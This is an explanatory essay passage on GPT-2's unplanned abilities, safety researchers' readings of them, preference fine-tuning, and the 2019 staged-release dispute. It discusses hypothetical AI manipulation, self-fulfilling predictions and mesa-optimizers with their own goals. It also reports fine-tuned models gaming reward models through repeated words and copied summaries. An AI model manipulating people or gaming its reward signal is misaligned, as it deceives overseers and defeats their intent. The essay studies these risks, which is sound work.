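The second objection is that if the web is full of "naturally occurring demonstrations", as OpenAI said, then people had already written the examples the model needed. They invented "TL;DR" and wrote the summaries that follow it, so each such post is effectively a labelled example. The French phrases explained on English pages are translation pairs. Radford and colleagues seem to have recognised this, since they thanked everyone who had written, shared or upvoted the text and noted that "many millions of people" had been involved. On this view, training "without supervision" means only that nobody at OpenAI collected the examples on purpose.

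Mitchell similarly described GPT-2's writing as a sophisticated mixing and matching of short phrases. She compared it to Mozart's musical dice games, in which players throw dice to combine ready-made passages, though GPT-2 was better at fitting the pieces together. She accepted that GPT-2 rarely repeated its training text word for word.

The overlap checks make it unlikely that GPT-2 got many of its test answers by reciting them. It could more plausibly have learned how French and English expressions correspond from examples of translation in its training data, and then applied this to new sentences. But a supervised translation system does the same with its sentence pairs, and people still say that it can translate. The objection therefore explains where the ability came from, but gives no reason to deny that GPT-2 had it.

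Calling the abilities "ready-made" also overstates what was in the text. The smallest of the four models trained on the same demonstrations as the largest, yet it did no better than a trivial method on general questions, so the demonstrations alone were not enough. The larger models did better because of something about their networks or how well they had learned to predict.

GPT-2's uneven success across subjects gives the objection some support. It could name the language spoken in Athens but not the one spoken in Mykonos, and it wrote better about Brexit than about technical matters. We would expect this if the model did best on the subjects people had written most about, but any system that learns from examples would show a similar pattern. A more direct test would be to remove the translations from the training text and train the model again. Nobody reported doing this with GPT-2, but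 researchers later tried some form of it with other models.

The sentiment unit is harder to explain this way. Customers expressed their opinions in the reviews, and some no doubt wrote "five stars". But no review shows how to keep a running estimate of its own tone in a single number, so the network had to construct that estimate itself.

### A larger model and no new idea

Other researchers were unimpressed because they saw nothing new in the method. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, made this case within days of the announcement in *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues* (2019). He wrote that OpenAI had trained a language model on a large dataset, shown that it was useful for tasks with little training data, and issued a "puffy press release", and that the world then "promptly lost its mind". In a Twitter post quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *For centuries people dreamed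 of a machine that can produce language*, he said the most remarkable thing about the controversy was how "unremarkable" the technology was.

Lipton thought the work was good but ordinary. In 2018, researchers had reused two other large models, ELMo and BERT, for many language tasks. A Google team had used a Transformer to compose piano pieces whose coherence over long stretches surprised him, and in 2015 he had trained networks to write product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. He expected that any of dozens of laboratories could have done the same as OpenAI within a month or two. OpenAI itself called GPT-2 "a direct scale-up" of the first GPT, which partly supports his view.

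Lipton was right that GPT-2's method was not new, but this doesn't make the findings less informative. If GPT-2 had used a new design, its abilities might have come from that design. Because it was so similar to its predecessor, the most likely explanations are its greater size and more varied text, as people who expected more from larger predictors had claimed. Lipton acknowledged that GPT-2 often did better than earlier approaches on tasks it had not been trained for, but he called the results "interesting but not surprising".

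Whether the results were surprising depended on what people had expected. One of Lipton's readers had published on machine learning in the 1980s before moving to another field. He thanked Lipton for the corrective but said he had had no idea such systems could produce long passages of coherent text. Corey Washington, who had been in linguistics at MIT in the mid-1980s, recalled that people there generally thought machine translation would never work. Asked whether he would have bet against OpenAI's procedure before seeing the results, he answered that he would have said "no way in hell".

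## How AI safety researchers read the two results

AI safety researchers try to prevent advanced AI systems from doing serious harm. Many worried most about systems that pursue goals, since such a system might pursue the wrong goal or take harmful steps towards a harmless one. Reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions, seemed likely to produce such systems. GPT-2 learned its abilities by predicting text, without such rewards. Safety researchers therefore cared less about its scores than about what a much stronger system of the same type would be like.

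Safety researchers' written reactions to the sentiment neuron in 2017 are hard to find. GPT-2 drew more comment, although some of it was about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model, including an item in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's newsletter *Want to be in the reference class* (2019). Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, was surprised that about ten times as much data and a network about ten times as large had achieved so much. He thought the result strongly supported the hypothesis that unsupervised learning, with enough computing power and varied data, can lead to generally capable AI.

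### A capable predictor without goals

The most hopeful interpretation appeared in February 2019 on LessWrong, an online forum where many safety researchers write. *Implications of GPT-2* (Gurkenglas, 2019) described stronger language models as a source of superintelligence that "doesn't automatically run into utility maximizers", which are systems that pick whichever action they expect to lead to the outcomes they value most. Gurkenglas made a similar point about the chess program a year later.

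The post sketches a use for such a predictor. A future model would write one side of a Turing test while a human judge wrote the other. If the judge could not tell the model from a person, the model could stand in for one, for instance by continuing the words of an AI safety researcher. Generating text takes far less computing power than training, so people could run many copies. Gurkenglas suggested having the copies work on AI safety as an HCH, Paul Christiano's scheme in which a person answers a question by handing parts of it to copies of themselves, who can do the same.

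This plan needs a predictor of web text to write new and correct research, which is a lot to expect. Other LessWrong users pointed out that a model asked for "a brilliant solution" would give what an average internet user considers brilliant. A prompt that introduced the writer as a prize-winning mathematician might do better, they added. One commenter on Gurkenglas's post doubted that GPT-2 could reliably find the median of five small numbers.

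Another asked whether GPT-2 was a maximizer after all, since training minimizes its prediction error. Gurkenglas answered that training only adjusts weights to improve a score, involves no actions such as manipulating a person, and is over by the time anyone uses the model. That is a fair description of how OpenAI trained GPT-2, but it doesn't establish what the trained weights compute. A commenter noted that they might contain an implicit model of the world.

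Gurkenglas also wrote that GPT-2 did not look like "AI services", a phrase from Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, which the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had published in January 2019. Drexler expected advanced AI to consist of many separate services that together could do whatever a single general system could. In his account, developers decide what each service is for, as builders of language systems had done before 2017. GPT-2 was one model with one training objective, and it had learned several tasks that nobody had assigned to it. This was weak evidence against Drexler in 2019, because specialized systems still did those tasks far better, and because a company could turn one general predictor into a set of services by writing a different prompt for each.

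Steven Byrnes made a more detailed case for prediction that summer. In July, *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (2019) proposed a system that models the world but has no concept of itself. By August he thought this precaution was unnecessary. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (2019) discusses systems that learn by predicting hidden parts of their data from the rest, and uses GPT-2 as an example of how far the method could already go. Byrnes argued that to train a question-answering system by reward, people must recognize good answers, which they often can't do for the questions they most need answered. A predictor first learns a model of the world without such rewards, and people can then look for safe ways to ask it questions.

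Byrnes considered the objection that a system trained to predict well might manipulate people into giving it text that is easier to predict. He replied that after each error, training changes the weights so that the network would have been more likely to get that symbol right. If the developers fix the training data and its order in advance, a plan to obtain easier text cannot lower any of these errors, so training does not tend to strengthen it. This argument applies well to GPT-2, because its predictions did not affect which page of WebText came next.

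Byrnes soon became less sure. In *Self-supervised learning & manipulative predictions* (20 August 2019), he considered a predictor whose answers people read and act on. For example, a published forecast that a bank will fail could cause the withdrawals that make it fail. If the system's model of the world includes the effects of its own answers, it might give self-fulfilling ones. A commenter objected that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights, puts no pressure on a system to do this. Byrnes was sympathetic, since he thought he had made the same argument a few weeks earlier. He later added a note to the first August post saying he was no longer excited about this direction.

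### Could a goal-seeking process form inside a predictor?

In the discussion under Gurkenglas's post, a commenter imagined that training had given a very capable network its own goal of completing its current prediction with a perfect score. The network might then produce harmful output that led people to run it many more times, in situations that it could not distinguish from its current one and that guaranteed a perfect score. It would then conclude that it was probably in one of those easy runs. Gurkenglas called this "imagining ghosts in the machine" and said that such reasoning would only increase the network's error during training. But Gurkenglas had made an exception for "inner optimizers", goal-seeking processes that training creates inside a network, and the commenter decided that the scenario was best described as one of these. Their disagreement was therefore mainly about what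 kind of program training might produce, rather than about GPT-2's training objective.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues treated this question most fully in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (June 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Training a neural network is optimization, since it searches for weights that lower the error, but the resulting network usually isn't an optimizer. If the network runs its own search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer.

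A mesa-optimizer's objective may differ from the one it was trained on. The paper's analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes but produced brains that pursue other things, so some people decide not to have children. In another example, a system learns to find the door in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to look for doors or for red things, and nobody can tell which from its performance until it meets a maze with blue doors.

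The paper also gives reasons why training might produce a search process at all. One is variety. Suppose a system faces N situations that each call for completely different behaviour. Training can supply P bits of selection in total, where each bit halves the set of possible behaviours. Producing a network that can itself supply x bits in any situation it meets costs f(x) of these. The selection available per situation is then

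(P − f(x)) / N + x

In an example with invented numbers, P = 1,000 and producing a network with x = 10 uses 500 bits. With 10 situations, training alone provides 100 bits for each, while the searching network gets 50 + 10 = 60. With 1,000 situations, training alone provides 1 bit for each, while the searching network gets 0.5 + 10 = 10.5. Producing a network that searches therefore becomes more advantageous as the situations become more varied.

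The other relevant reason is that systems often have to predict people. Predicting a person might require a process similar to human judgement, "complete with internal motives", and this could apply wherever people produced the training data. The paper's discussion of these conditions is mostly about reinforcement learning, but both seem to fit WebText, which people wrote and which covers a huge range of subjects. On this argument, the breadth that gave GPT-2 its unplanned abilities might also make a goal-seeking process more likely in its successors. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that restricting systems to narrow tasks, as with AI services, could help reduce the risk.

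It is unclear how strongly the argument applies to text prediction. Hubinger and colleagues say that their formula rests on questionable simplifications. One of these, that each case requires completely different behaviour, fits text poorly because grammar learned from one web page helps on nearly all the others. Hubinger and colleagues also point out that developers usually use far more computing power to train a model than to run it, which favours a network of ready-made rules of thumb over one that searches. GPT-2 has 48 layers to compute each prediction, which leaves little room for a long search. The way the GPT-2 chess program lost its queen also suggests that it used rules of thumb more than search.

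A model can also represent someone's goals without having them. A model that continues a swindler's letter has to predict what the swindler would write next, which could involve working out how to deceive the reader. The letter might do harm even if the model had no goals of its own. A model with a lasting objective would be more dangerous, since the objective could affect its output whoever it was imitating. Gurkenglas's argument is a reason to doubt that prediction error itself becomes such an objective, but it doesn't rule out harm from imitation.

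Hubinger and colleagues were sure that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but said that nobody knew whether future systems would. They explained that testing could not easily settle the matter, because whether a network is an optimizer depends on its internal computation, and a network that searches can behave just like one that doesn't. Researchers would have to examine that computation directly, and in 2019 they could interpret very little of it.

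### Human concepts inside networks

Chris Olah, who led OpenAI's Clarity team, was more optimistic about understanding the inner workings of neural networks than most people in AI safety. Evan Hubinger described Olah's position in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* in November 2019, after long exchanges with him. He warned that the post was an interpretation and might not match what Olah believed. According to Hubinger, Olah thought that networks learn meaningful features, and that people could understand a whole network if they were willing to inspect every neuron. The resulting explanation might be as long as the source code of the Linux kernel, but people would be able to follow it.

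Olah thought larger networks would not always be harder to interpret. Very simple models are easy to interpret, and somewhat larger ones are confusing, he suspected, because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. Stronger models have clearer concepts, and he found InceptionV1, an image classifier, easier to interpret than the older and weaker AlexNet. He expected this improvement to continue until models reached roughly human-level performance, after which their concepts would stay clear but become alien to people. Shah had guessed much the same without knowing Olah's views. In August 2019, according to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, Shah had estimated a roughly 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from those most concerned about that risk.

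If Olah was right, developers could audit a system before using it and start again if it had learned something dangerous. His team practised with a game in which one researcher secretly altered a network, perhaps so that it labelled any picture with both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Another researcher then had to find the change by inspecting the network, without looking at its mistakes. Olah also imagined "microscope AI", in which people would train a model only to predict, study what it had learned, and take any action themselves. He did not expect this approach to compete well with systems that act.

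In his post, Hubinger takes his evidence about concepts from image classifiers and does not mention the sentiment unit. The unit would have supported Olah's view that networks learn meaningful features. It was also a small version of microscope AI, because researchers could look inside a predictor to learn something about how a review was developing.

Olah wanted methods that reliably find whatever is wrong in a network, without having to "get lucky". OpenAI's researchers found the sentiment unit partly by luck, while working on something else, and they had labelled examples of sentiment. An auditor looking for an unknown and possibly dangerous concept would have no labelled examples of it.

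Some writers hoped that networks would learn much more complex concepts in the same way, including human values. Byrnes expected a system trained on what people write to acquire "an excellent predictive understanding" of typical human behaviour. If asked how someone might find a cure for Alzheimer's disease, it would describe the kind of cure people would want and look for, not one that exploits a loophole in the word "cure". A year later *Alignment By Default* (2020), an essay on LessWrong, asked whether a strong enough unsupervised learner would "learn human values". It gave AI about a 10% chance of turning out aligned without special effort.

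The sentiment unit is weak evidence for this hope because sentiment in reviews is close to the easiest case. Almost every review expresses it, it runs along a single scale, and readers mostly agree about which reviews are favourable, so researchers could check the unit against labels. People disagree about values and often write one thing and do another, so researchers have no comparable set of right answers for finding or testing a representation of values. The 2017 representation also worked much less well on text other than reviews, and an AI system's grasp of human values would matter most in situations unlike its training data.

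A model can also represent a concept without acting on it. The review model used its sentiment unit to predict both praise and complaints. Similarly, a model that represented human values accurately could use them to predict what a kind person or a cruel one would say. Someone would still have to connect that representation to the system's behavior, and make sure the system follows those values rather than violating them.

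### Training GPT-2 on human judgements

Some of OpenAI's safety researchers treated GPT-2's abilities as a starting point that people could shape through further training. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained it on human judgements of sentiment, description and summaries. Radford and Christiano were among the eight authors. Proposals for supervising advanced AI, including Christiano's, relied on people and AI systems communicating about complicated questions. Ziegler and colleagues saw work on natural language as a necessary step towards testing those proposals. They also expected the method to make models more useful on tasks that people can judge but cannot define with a formula.

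They used the GPT-2 model with 36 layers, the second largest, and trained it as follows:

1. GPT-2 writes four continuations of the same text, and a paid worker picks the best.
2. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It starts as a copy of GPT-2 with a new last layer and gives each continuation y of a text x a score r(x, y).
3. Reinforcement learning adjusts GPT-2 so that it writes continuations with higher scores.

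The reward model's training assumes that the worker picks continuation y_b with probability

e^r(x, y_b) / Σᵢ e^r(x, yᵢ)

A model that chases high scores alone can find text that the reward model rates highly and no person would. In a trial in which a program stood in for the workers and rewarded positive sentiment, it produced strings such as "easily easily easily!" The researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model:

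R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here ρ is the original model's probability for the continuation, π is the adjusted model's, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution gives each continuation a probability proportional to ρ(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β). Suppose the original model writes a neutral continuation 90% of the time and a cheerful one 10% of the time, with scores r of 0 and 2. The cheerful one rises to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.5. A continuation the original model would never write stays at zero, so in this sense the method selects among things GPT-2 could already write, although it can make rare ones common.

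For sentiment, workers read passages from books and chose the most "positive and happy" continuation. After training on 5,000 of these choices, the model was compared with the original, and workers from the same company preferred the trained model for 88% of the passages. A separate model, trained on 5,000 choices of the most vivid description, was preferred 86% of the time. Using 20,000 comparisons brought no clear improvement. Ziegler and colleagues thought so few comparisons were needed possibly for a reason related to the 2017 finding that a predictor can learn to classify sentiment from very few labels. This is a practical benefit of concepts that models learn without being trained for them, since people only had to indicate which one they cared about.

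Ziegler and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-2 to score highly with a classifier that had learned sentiment from Amazon reviews. Workers preferred the version trained on their own choices to this one 77% of the time. A happy turn in a novel evidently differs somewhat from a favourable review, so relying on a ready-made concept of sentiment because it worked well on reviews would have steered the stories towards something slightly different from what people wanted.

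Summaries went less well. The researchers collected 60,000 comparisons each for Reddit posts and for news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*, and prompted the model with "TL;DR:" as in the original GPT-2 tests. Workers preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's for 96% of the posts and 91% of the articles, and to summaries written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But the trained model had mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news, and workers slightly preferred the first three sentences of the text to its summaries.

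Nobody had designed GPT-2 to copy or asked it to, but it picked up the habit from training on human judgements. The workers' instructions were to mark down inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying, but a copied sentence is usually true. In two checks of 30 summaries per model, the researchers found that 26 and 29 of the trained model's summaries were accurate, compared with 6 of the original's each time. Copying is also quick to check, so workers in a hurry may have rewarded it. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the workers had judged something different from the quality the researchers wanted the model to learn.

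One mistake in the code had a worse result. A change reversed the sign of the reward, so that training favoured the continuations people would like least. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also reversed the sign of the penalty, which kept the text close to natural language. The workers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested letting any of the people rating the text halt the training, just as a worker in Toyota's factories can pull a cord to stop the production line.

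## The staged release of GPT-2 and the dispute over it

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019, it published a paper, code for generating text, and the smallest of the four models. It withheld the three larger models, the training code and WebText because it feared that people would use large language models "to generate deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Researchers in the field usually shared their trained models, so the decision immediately started an argument.

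### Four models in nine months

In February OpenAI called its decision an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and promised only to discuss the matter again in six months. In May it announced a plan to publish the models one at a time, which it called "staged release". The gaps between releases were meant to give people time to study each model before a stronger one came out.

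| Date in 2019 | Parameters, as first announced | Parameters, corrected | Released with the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 117 million | 124 million | paper, code for generating text |
| May | 345 million | 355 million | part of WebText, sample texts from all four models |
| August | 762 million | 774 million | report on the first six months, template contract for sharing models |
| 5 November | 1,542 million | 1,558 million | program for detecting GPT-2's text |

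The models did not grow between February and August. OpenAI switched to the higher counts in its August announcement without explaining why, but the design of the models points to a likely cause. A Transformer of this kind has roughly

12 × L × d² + (V + C) × d

parameters, where L is the number of layers, d how many numbers each layer holds per word piece, V the size of the vocabulary, and C how many word pieces the model can take in at once. For the smallest GPT-2, L is 12, d is 768, V is 50,257 and C is 1,024. This gives 84.9 million + 39.4 million, or about 124 million. The first GPT had a vocabulary of only about 40,500 pieces. With that number in the formula, the result is 117 million, and the same substitution reproduces the other three old counts to within about a million. Somebody probably counted GPT-2's parameters with its predecessor's vocabulary.

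From May on, OpenAI also shared the two largest models privately, and by August it had four research partners. Cornell University studied whether people believe GPT-2's text, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies studied how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon worked on the model's biases, and the University of Texas at Austin worked on detecting text from fine-tuned versions. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the whole process, summarizes the contract, which limited the partners' independence. Partners could use the models only for approved research, had to report every four weeks, and had to send OpenAI any manuscript 30 days before submitting it. OpenAI could forbid publication, but only on safety grounds.

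Other groups were catching up. In May OpenAI released the second-smallest model, partly because it thought many groups could already train a similar one. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a model of the same type with 8.3 billion parameters, over five times as many as GPT-2. ADTmag's *OpenAI Language Model Update* (2019) reported that the full GPT-2 came out on 5 November. Larger language models were already public, but OpenAI had kept to its schedule to give other developers a complete test case of a staged release.

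### Fluent text and unknown abilities

In its February announcement, OpenAI listed four malicious uses: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, filling social media with abusive or fake posts, and producing spam and phishing messages. People could already do all of this, but the worry was that a program would make it much cheaper. Such a program needs to write fluent English in a chosen style, which is close to what next-word prediction trains a model to do. GPT-2 wrote better than most people expected, but people could see the risk without discovering a hidden ability in it.

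OpenAI introduced its list of possible misuses with a parenthesis about "other applications we can't yet anticipate". Jack Clark, who worked on policy at OpenAI, expanded on this when he told the Guardian that if people cannot anticipate everything a model can do, they have to probe it to find out. His point that a model might have unknown abilities was separate from the argument about fake news, which concerned who would abuse a known ability, although the two usually appeared together.

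The two arguments also lead to different actions. Researchers can judge the danger of fake news by measuring how convincing the text is and how easily a detector catches it. Finding unknown abilities takes many people trying many things, and withholding a model leaves fewer people to try. OpenAI compromised by sharing the larger models with partners, but the partners studied whether people believe generated text, as well as extremism, bias and detection. OpenAI did not describe any of them as looking for other abilities in GPT-2.

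Translation and summarization played no visible part in the argument about fake news. OpenAI listed translation as a beneficial application, and almost any existing translation program would have given a propagandist a better French article. In the argument about unknown abilities, they served as a precedent. GPT-2 could translate a little even though OpenAI had tried to remove foreign-language pages from its training data, so it might also be able to do something harmful that nobody had tested. The inference is reasonable but has little evidence behind it, because the researchers found these abilities by testing tasks they could name in advance, and the abilities were weak and harmless.

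Solaiman and colleagues came across something similar while checking the models for biases. They gave GPT-2 a sentence in Bangla about eating two bananas a day. The largest model continued in Bangla or a related language more often than the next largest did, but much of its output was strings of characters that weren't words.

### Reviews to order

OpenAI showed how easily someone could steer GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on Amazon reviews, the same kind of text used to train the model that contained the sentiment unit. A user could then choose a star rating and a product category and get a matching review. In May OpenAI said it had considered this review generator, among other things, when deciding what to release.

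The 2017 model could already write praise or complaints when researchers set the value of its sentiment unit, and OpenAI had published that model's weights without any such precaution. GPT-2 wrote better, and users could choose the product as well as the tone. But control over sentiment was no longer a surprise, and OpenAI had trained GPT-2 for it using customers' review ratings. The review generator is therefore evidence about the danger of fluent text but provides little evidence about unknown abilities.

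Withholding the larger models did not prevent people from using GPT-2 to write fake reviews. Solaiman and colleagues report that David Adelani and other outside researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download, to write fake Yelp and Amazon reviews that people found convincing. The researchers' best detector classified the Amazon reviews with 97% accuracy, so a shopping site might have caught many fakes that its customers would probably have missed.

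### The case against withholding

Researchers disagreed about OpenAI's motives as well as its decision. According to MIT Technology Review (2019), some considered the decision a sensible precaution and others a publicity stunt. The day after the announcement, Jeremy Howard of fast.ai reported in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that academics working on language had reacted mostly with hostility, complaining that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI was keeping it secret to create hype. Howard, who had helped develop methods for reusing language models, agreed that GPT-2 involved no new algorithm. But every layperson he had spoken to was stunned by it, and he thought the hardest step in developing a technology is often showing that it can work at all.

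Howard then estimated what it would cost someone else to build GPT-2. OpenAI had trained the first GPT in a month on eight graphics processors, and GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so eighty processors would need about a month. Renting them would cost around $50,000, or perhaps $100,000 with mistakes. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight processors and a computer to hold them for about $20,000.

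Howard argued that at that price, withholding the model would mainly stop small organizations. He thought serious harm was most likely to come from a foreign government, which could easily pay, while its targets would have less chance to study the model or build defences with it. But he expected that it would take at least a couple of months for anyone to replicate GPT-2, and he valued the warning. People who find a software flaw usually help others prepare before they publish the details. His conclusion on whether OpenAI should release the model was "Frankly, I don't know."

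In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), Stanford researcher Hugh Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy, such as nuclear weapons, from technologies that deceive. He argued that societies have to restrict access to nuclear weapons because knowing about them does not protect anyone from fallout, but that deception loses much of its power once people know it is possible. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people realized that photographs could be faked, whereas thirty years of Photoshop had done little damage because everyone knew about it. Zhang expected the same to happen with fake text.

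Zhang also argued that researchers make progress by building on each other's code and models, and that openness lets them check extraordinary claims. People would believe OpenAI's results on GPT-2 because of its reputation, but it had earned that reputation with earlier open work. Other laboratories might follow its example and withhold models with less reason. The staged release did make the results harder to check, because the best scores in the GPT-2 paper came from the largest model, which outsiders could not download until November.

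Zhang thought the published samples were too incoherent for anyone to misuse directly. He corrected part of this criticism after Alec Radford told him that he had linked to the wrong set of unselected samples. The right ones were much closer in quality to OpenAI's chosen stories. Zhang also allowed that a short delay might be wise for an especially dangerous technology of deception, and asked OpenAI to name a date for the full release if it thought GPT-2 was such a technology. The staged release was fairly close to this, although OpenAI did not fix a date in advance.

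The comparison with Photoshop is persuasive for a single striking fake, because a sceptical reader can refuse to believe it. It is less persuasive for spam or fake reviews, which do harm through volume even if only a few readers believe them. In a reply to Zhang, The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* disputed the more basic assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

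Before anyone raised the point about replication, OpenAI had written in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. It claimed only that its decision would limit how many did so at first and leave more time for discussion. The charge of hype is harder to settle because it concerns motives. OpenAI did release every model within nine months. But its staff found some people discussing ways to misuse GPT-2 on the forums they monitored, and Solaiman and colleagues attributed this interest to the press coverage.

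### Two student replications

Within months, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, tested the claim that GPT-2 was easy to replicate. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) describes training a model with the same number of parameters in about a week on specialized processors that Google lent him for free. He had never worked with Transformers. The project took him around 200 hours and cost him €600–800, mostly for preparing data and testing code. He announced that he would publish the model on 1 July unless someone convinced him not to.

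Leahy changed his mind after talking to other researchers, and he also learned that his model was far worse than he had thought. His *Addendum* (2019) lists the perplexities he obtained with OpenAI's help (lower is better).

| Test | GPT-2 | Leahy's model |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-2 | 18.67 | 43.79 |
| LAMBADA | 8.63 | 109.47 |
| Penn Treebank | 36.51 | 202.29 |

He had at least as much computing power as OpenAI, but differences in the training setup had spoiled the result. He had also let test data mix with his training data, which made his evaluation misleading. He doubted that the model wrote even as well as the smallest GPT-2. He still kept it private, partly because someone might use it as a starting point for a better one.

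Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, came much closer. They and their colleagues published *OpenGPT-2* in August 2019, shortly after OpenAI released its second-largest model. Neither student had worked on language modelling before. They adapted the public code of GROVER, a news-writing model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, and rebuilt WebText from Reddit links as well as they could from OpenAI's description. Their model's perplexities were similar to GPT-2's on most datasets. They valued the computing time, which Google again provided, at about $50,000, the same as Howard's basic estimate.

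Gokaslan and colleagues released the model because so many others could do the same, and because they considered large language models the best available tool for detecting machine-written text. From then on, OpenAI was withholding a model that had a public equivalent. Leahy's failure shows that reproducing the model still took skill or luck in June, so the delay had some effect, but it had mostly worn off after six months.

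The students' dataset, OpenWebText, remained in use after the dispute. In April 2023 people were still downloading it nearly 500,000 times a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). Replication also kept getting cheaper. Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*, describes a program by Andrej Karpathy that retrained the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes on eight processors.

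### Do people believe GPT-2's news stories?

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and asked people whether they found the result credible. At first they chose the three or four most readable of every 20 continuations, as a human propagandist might. Readers found the chosen stories credible about 66% of the time for the 355-million-parameter model and around 75% for the two larger models, which was not statistically different from the rate for the real articles. The gap between GPT-2 and the *Times* was wider in one group that OpenAI cited in August, at 72% to 83%.

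A later study left out the human selection, so it better reflected what spammers could do in bulk. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each model from the first sentence of an article about a seized North Korean cargo ship, and a program removed stray material such as advertisements. For each model, 200 online workers each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain added the three ratings and rescaled the sum to a credibility score of up to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the largest. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant.

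In November OpenAI cited the small difference as a reason to release the largest model, since it would add little danger to what was already public. That argument is sound about the added danger, but the August release may have carried most of the risk. OpenAI had said at the time that the earlier credibility results made it more cautious about releasing models. The study also covered only one news event, and its report includes no score for a real article under the same conditions, so it is more useful for comparing the models than for judging how convincing any of them was.

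The readers' comments are perhaps more worrying than the scores. Many readers noticed mistakes but explained them away because the story seemed plausible, though one objected that a story described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. Several suspected fake news, but nobody suggested that a machine had written the text, even though newspapers around the world had reported on GPT-2 eight months earlier. This counts against Zhang's hope that publicity would be enough to protect people, although the survey did not directly ask who or what the author was.

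### Fine-tuning on propaganda

At the Middlebury Institute, Alex Newhouse, Jason Blazakis and Kris McGuffie collected manifestos, speeches and other writings from four kinds of extremists (white supremacists, Marxist-Leninists, anarchists and jihadists) and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 on each collection. They then used each copy to generate roughly 50 texts on the greatest danger facing the world.

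Each copy quickly picked up the vocabulary of its sources, and a program that sorted the texts by topic clearly separated the ideologies. The copy trained on white-supremacist texts sometimes produced arguments for the wrong side, including several lines attacking Christianity. Newhouse and colleagues traced this to a passage in one manifesto that sets out such arguments to refute them. GPT-2 had learned the text's content but did not always distinguish the writer's opinions from those of others.

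The study supports the view that fine-tuning makes GPT-2 more useful to extremists. But it measured how consistent the vocabulary and topics were, not whether the texts would persuade anyone or save an extremist much work. As with the review generator, people had chosen the ability and supplied the examples.

### Detecting machine-written text

A simple detector that counted words and word pairs could tell GPT-2's text from pages of WebText with 88% accuracy for the smallest model but only 74% for the largest. Guessing would give 50%. When GPT-2 chose each word piece from its 40 most probable options, accuracy rose to 97% for the smallest model and 93% for the largest. Limiting the options makes the writing more predictable and leaves a statistical trace. By contrast, human raters in a study that Solaiman and colleagues cite found such text harder to recognize as machine-written than text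 with more random choices.

OpenAI's best detector was a fine-tuned version of RoBERTa, a language model that fills in missing words rather than generating text from left to right. It detected the largest GPT-2's output with about 95% accuracy. But if 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were machine-written, a detector that classified 95% of each kind correctly would flag 95 of those posts and also 495 of the 9,900 that people wrote, so about five in six flagged posts would be human-written. OpenAI estimated that a detector in real use would need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. Short texts are harder to classify, and accuracy reached about 90% only from around 70 words, which is longer than many comments and spam messages.

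Fine-tuning made detection harder. In one of OpenAI's tests, accuracy fell to 76% after researchers fine-tuned the model on Amazon reviews without updating the detector. GROVER, which can also be used as a detector, missed most of the Middlebury group's extremist texts. But it almost never flagged human writing, so if it flags even 1% or 2% of the posts from a network of accounts, investigators have reason to look more closely.

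These results weaken the claim that defenders needed the model itself. RoBERTa was a better detector than a GPT-2 model of similar size fine-tuned for the same job, which suggests that the best detector need not be the model that wrote the text. Detectors did improve when trained on text from larger models, but OpenAI had supplied such text in May, with about 250,000 samples from each model and setting. Defenders could therefore have had much of what they needed without the weights, though they would still have lacked text from fine-tuned versions, which is harder to detect.

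### Little sign of misuse

OpenAI's staff monitored websites and anonymous forums known for disinformation and hate campaigns. They found people discussing how to use GPT-2 for spam and phishing, and a few explicit plans, but they found no shared code or attacks. These discussions had declined by mid-May, and the people involved seemed to know little about machine learning. In November, OpenAI concluded that there was "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

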